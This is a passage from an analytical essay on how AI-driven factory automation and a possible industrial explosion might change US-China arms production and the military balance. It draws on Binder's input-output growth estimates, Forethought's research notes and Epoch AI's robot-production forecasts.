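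South Korea can deliver arms quickly. Poland signed contracts for South Korean tanks and howitzers in August 2022 and received the first ones that December, partly because South Korea was willing to send weapons meant for its own army. Japan makes Patriot interceptors under license, but only about 30 a year. Reuters reported in 2024 that a shortage of American-made seekers was holding up a plan to make more. The American interceptor plant depends on the same seekers.

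Adding up allied capacity assumes that the allies would join the war. South Korea might stay out of a war over Taiwan to avoid one with North Korea. South Korean and Japanese shipyards are also within range of Chinese missiles, and American law keeps most of the Navy's shipbuilding in the United States. Allied shipbuilders may help most by teaching American shipyards their methods before a war, or by repairing ships and building cargo vessels during one.

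### Which side has the better case

The best argument that China would gain more is that it already has the factories. It can adopt a new AI model within months, while the United States would need years to build shipyards, foundries and magnet plants. China also builds more new plants, where automation tends to work better than in old ones. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill of the research organization Forethought, discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build the most capable AI and still achieve industrial dominance.

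The best argument that the United States would gain more is that its arms plants have more room to improve. Its submarine yards have orders they can't fill and too few skilled workers, so they can use the labor AI saves to build more. A Chinese yard with enough welders may only cut its costs. AI that programs machines for small batches would also suit American arms plants, which often make a few complex weapons at a time. If AI raised output by 50 percent in the United States and 20 percent in China, the ratio of Chinese to American output would fall, even though China might still add more weapons.

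The case that China would gain more has better evidence today, because China already has the robots and shipyards, while no American arms plant has shown an increase in finished weapons from AI. China is therefore likely to add more weapons than the United States if AI produces similar percentage gains in both countries. It is much less certain that the ratio of Chinese to American weapons would shift in China's favor.

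Comparing labor hours per finished weapon before and after plants adopt AI would help show whether China or the United States would gain more. The US Navy could collect those figures for its own yards, but China is unlikely to publish them. Knowing what limits Chinese arms output would also help. AI will add few weapons until the government buys more if the limit is orders, but the gains could come sooner if it is skilled labor.

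A third test is whether factories need the newest models. Researchers could give the latest model to one group of plants and a year-old model to a similar group. If both groups did equally well, the American lead in models would give the United States little advantage in production.

Even if plants did need the newest models, a short lead would matter little while the gains from AI are small. Suppose AI adds 5 percent a year to output and Chinese plants get each improvement a year late. The delay would give American plants an advantage of about 5 percent, much smaller than China's existing lead in ships or drones. If AI doubled output every year, the same delay would give American plants a twofold advantage.

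## If machines could do all factory work

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects output to double roughly every year once machines can do all factory work (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, which he thinks is still well beyond current systems. A country with such AI could manufacture its workers as well as its machines, and the result would be an industrial explosion.

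Few analysts have asked how full factory automation would affect the military balance. CNAS (2026) wrote in August that AGI's effect on the rivalry between the United States and China had received comparatively little rigorous attention. Most existing calculations come from researchers who take the scenario seriously, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions used.

### How Binder reaches a yearly doubling

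If Americans built many more factories today, they could not staff them. Binder says this is why they consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. With robot workers, they could put nearly all their output into new factories, power stations and robots. Growth would then depend on how quickly that equipment could produce more equipment.

Binder estimates this speed from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilize. The latest detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017. The calculation has four steps:

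1. For each industry, find the materials, power and services that go into a dollar's worth of output.
2. Add the machines and buildings the industry needs, and the share of them that wears out each year.
3. Replace the workers with robots and computing power, and count the cost of both.
4. Find the mix of industries that can all grow together at the fastest steady rate if they reinvest everything.

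The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find that maximum rate. Let x be the list of every industry's output. A gives the inputs each industry uses up per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment it needs. If g is the growth rate, then:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The maximum rate is the value of g for which this equation holds with positive output in every industry.

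Suppose that in a single industry, $100 of machinery makes $100 of goods a year, uses $30 of materials and power, and needs $10 of replacement parts. The remaining $60 buys more machinery, so the industry grows at a rate of 60 percent a year. If it reinvests continuously, it doubles in about 14 months.

The real economy gives a similar result. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which uses 398 of the industries, adds one obstacle at a time:

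| Assumption, added to those above it | Doubling time at current plant hours | Doubling time around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining, oil and gas need twice the equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

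Even with construction delays, output would double in well under two years. Consumption affects the doubling time more than these delays do. The price of robots has little effect, because they are a small part of the equipment an economy needs. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that output could double in four to eight months if plants stopped paying for things that only people need, such as offices, and chose methods suited to cheap labor.

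The arithmetic is fairly convincing if machines can do everything. But a table of about 400 industries averages over individual plants, so it can't show, for instance, that only one American plant makes the explosive RDX. Bottlenecks like this could delay missile production for years, even if the rest of the economy were growing very fast.

### What a two-year lead would be worth

Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Under Lanchester's square law, four times as many weapons would offset a sixteenfold edge in quality. RAND treats a ninefold edge as about the most a state can expect against a sophisticated rival.

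The lead would be smaller at first, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots and machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation, which grows more slowly than most heavy industry, to take about four years to double and another two to double again. If a rival followed the same path two years later, then by the sixth year the leader would have quadrupled its generation and the rival would have doubled its own, a two-to-one lead that offsets only a fourfold edge in quality.

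Arms production could grow sooner than electricity generation. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the United States makes so little of them now. But machines used to make missiles can't make more machines at the same time. The first part of the series compares two countries that start equal. One reinvests everything and the other only half, and after two years the first produces about twice as much. A state that arms early may therefore be weaker later, while one that waits could have few new weapons if war breaks out.

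Existing weapons stocks also reduce the leader's advantage. Suppose two states each start with five years' worth of weapons output and lose none of these weapons. The leader gets robot factories two years before its rival, and each state's weapons output doubles every year once it has them.

| Years after the leader starts | Lead in yearly output | Lead in total weapons | Quality edge this offsets |
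|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 1.33 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 2.35 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 6 | 4 to 1 | 3.35 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

The assumed two-year head start is also generous. In Stanford FSI's interview *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra of the AI company Anthropic estimated that American models led Chinese ones by six to nine months. He thought the lead could be about 18 months if Chinese developers stopped distilling American models, or training their own models on the outputs. With yearly doubling, a nine-month lead would multiply output by 1.7. China's manufacturing already produces about 1.6 times as much value as America's, so the United States would barely draw level.

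The country with the best models might not be the first to have robot factories, either. TIME's *China Dominates the Physical AI Race* reports that China accounted for over 80 percent of the world's humanoid robot installations in 2025.

### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expect large gains even before robots replace factory workers. Their paper, which they call a rough research note, describes three stages:

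- *AI-directed human labor.* Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises them in real time, coordinates teams and improves the process.
- *Autonomous robot factories.* Robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more robots.
- *Nanotechnology.* Very small machines build things and copy themselves. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, so the number of such machines might double in days or weeks.

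They estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold, based on three rough guesses: better advice would double workers' productivity, better organization would triple firms' productivity, and people who lose office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives twelve, which they round to about ten. The first two guesses rest on studies that found that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and top firms about three times the average.

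Those gaps don't show that AI could close them, because a top firm may have newer machines or charge higher prices. Binder's series reports that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50 percent more from the same inputs than an average plant, but it attributes only a third of the spread to things AI could fix, such as management. That implies a gain of about 17 percent rather than 200 percent. Increasing output tenfold would also take roughly ten times the steel, motors and explosives, however well AI directed the workers.

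A much smaller gain in the first stage could still matter to armed forces because it could come before robots are available. American shipyards, which have many new workers and too few experienced ones, would be an obvious place to seek it.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would initially double about once a year. One of their methods uses American factories, whose equipment is worth about twice the value they add each year. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which better management by AI might cut to one. The other method starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Including the new factories that would also have to be built raises the estimate to about a year.

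This result agrees with Binder's, but the two are not independent, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the first method. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that growth might instead keep speeding up, because more output would buy more robots and research, which would raise output further. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. The essay illustrates this with a formula in which Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant:

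Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose Country A starts with an output of 60, Country B starts with 40, and k is 0.01 per year. After 18 months, A produces 600 and B produces 100, so A's share of their combined output rises from 60 to 86 percent. Two months later the formula gives A infinite output, so it can describe only part of any real country's growth.

Davidson considers several objections. Countries that trade with each other grow as one bloc, so the leader would need more than half of world output to leave the others behind. The United States produces about a quarter, but together with its allies it produces more than half. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade could reduce output sharply for a while, but a very fast-growing economy would soon recover. Members of a winning bloc might also fear that some of them would later leave the others behind.

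Davidson takes copying most seriously. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American AI companies could earn a great deal by selling their systems to German manufacturers, for example, whose workers would then build the new robots in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The essay deliberately leaves out military intervention, a large omission for any question about the military balance.

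### How many robots factories could build by 2030

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids, 570,000 robotic arms and 16 million drones in 2025. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, but from a small base, and buyers mostly wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms took about eight years to double.

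Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand jumps at the end of 2027. They use earlier production surges as a guide. American fighter production, for example, was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8 a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar acceleration in robotics would bring humanoid production to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

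An estimate based on factories and parts is lower. With unlimited money, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. An American carmaker could convert an existing plant in six to ten months.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, one type of these gears, each year, and a humanoid needs about six. That is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no one else buys the reducers. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could expand the supply 10- to 30-fold after a jump in demand.

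| Humanoids per year by the end of 2030 | Epoch AI's judgment |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | plausible if reducer output grows quickly and factories open on time |
| over 15 million | only if things go unusually well |

The study mostly leaves out robots that help build other robots, which is the main mechanism in Binder's account. It also assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. Both choices make its estimates too low for a full industrial explosion, though probably not for the first two or three years, when there would be few robots to help. The estimates also depend on capable robots existing by the end of 2027.

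Even at the low end of the range, 1.5 million robots a year, the world would need only a little over two months to build enough robots to match the hours worked in the American defense industrial base. That base had about 1.1 million workers in 2021. Binder's series counts one robot working around the clock as about four full-time workers, so 275,000 robots could supply the same number of hours. Arms plants would probably run short of presses, furnaces, explosives and tested parts before they ran short of robots.

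Differences in construction time could also widen the gap between rivals. Binder's series gives growth rates for different average delays. The average delay is taken to be half the construction time, because builders don't commit all the materials on the first day. If factories take six months to build, as they can in China, the economy grows at a rate of 0.70 a year. If they take two years, the rate is 0.59. If two rivals started out equal, the faster builder would produce about 1.7 times as much as the slower one after five years.

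### Would capable robots follow from capable AI?

Binder argues that robots mainly lack a good enough operator, and that an AI able to do every remote job could fill that role, since some of those jobs already require real-time control and spatial reasoning. People have used remotely controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have used such machines to operate on patients.

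Recent experience gives some reason for doubt. AI systems have produced original proofs for long-standing mathematical problems, yet BMW's humanoid robots were still slower than people in August 2026. Davidson and Hadshar also expect physical work to be automated later than mental work, partly because data about it is expensive to collect. According to CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, the largest economic effects so far have come from mature factory robots rather than humanoid prototypes.

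Moravec's paradox is the idea that movements easy for people are hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a numerical example in which machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The example assumes that physical work needs 10 million times as much computing as cognitive work and that the supply of computing grows by only about 20 percent a year. If the supply doubled every year, the times would be about 3 and 27 years. The example shows how a long gap could arise, but it is poor evidence of how long the gap will be.

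Machines might never be able to do some tasks. In the "weak links" model of the economists Jones and Tonetti, every task is essential, so total production stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks can do the remaining ones. If humans still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers.

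Binder's reply holds only if those people can do the remaining work and adding workers speeds it up. A larger staff could test more rocket motors at once, but it couldn't shorten a test that takes 18 months. This limit would affect established weapons less than new designs.

### Energy, minerals and chips

Binder thinks natural resources would slow growth but not prevent it. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and burning coal would seriously damage the climate. In Binder's series, the doubling time rises from 0.9 years to 1.5 years with solar panels and batteries, or 1.4 years with nuclear power, before accounting for construction delays and consumption.

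The calculation treats the country as a closed economy, but real states import many materials. According to Binder's series, producers might have to mine and process 50 to 100 times the weight of the dysprosium they need for heat-resistant magnets. China already requires licenses to export such metals and could slow an American expansion by withholding them.

Chip plants could be another limit. One online commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought they might be the main one, because they are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that they make up a small fraction of the equipment a growing economy needs. That shows a country could afford them, but it might still be unable to build them quickly.

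### Restraint, theft and attack

Governments could decide not to let machines take over production. Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, because any country that allowed robots would become vastly richer within a few years. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. A reader of Binder's series pointed out that an arms race could absorb any amount of output, even if consumers didn't want that much.

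These arguments are about what would happen after full automation. Vasco Grilo wrote, in his introduction to a repost of Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. That is a fair criticism of the essay's confident title. The technical series leaves open the possibility that full automation won't happen.

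A rival could try to steal the leader's AI. A reader in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that spying would become much harder once AI systems rather than people held the secrets. A rival that succeeded would still have to build the factories, though a country with China's existing industry could do that sooner than most.

The same reader thought that even a small nation could outgrow the world with enough of a head start, if others didn't attack it or impose a very strong embargo. That condition would be hard to meet, because new power stations and steelworks are visible from space and the slow first years would give rivals time to respond. A state that expected to be outproduced four to one would have a stronger motive to strike early than Japan had in 1941.

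Nuclear weapons might discourage such an attack, and they would limit what the leader could do with its lead. But if the leader could build interceptors in enormous numbers, its rival might doubt that its missiles would get through. The rival would then have a reason to act before the interceptors were built.

### Weapons that could make numbers irrelevant

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction. A state with such a weapon might not need more missiles than its rival. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson cites the nuclear bomb as a technology that brought a decisive advantage. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead. If so, an industrial lead might matter more for the inventions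 it pays for than for the number of weapons it produces.

New weapons could also arrive before robot factories, since AI would probably speed up research before it automated physical work. But Davidson and Hadshar note that some technologies need physical equipment for experiments, which would delay them until industry had grown.

The atomic bomb supports only part of this argument. The United States needed huge plants and more than 100,000 workers to make the material for a few bombs, and by the time it used them, Germany had surrendered and Japan was close to defeat. The American monopoly did not give the United States control over Soviet policy, and it ended after four years, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 with help from stolen designs.

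A decisive weapon designed by AI would weaken the claim that output decides wars. AI that could break into factory software would be especially dangerous to a country whose factories no longer had workers able to run the machines by hand.
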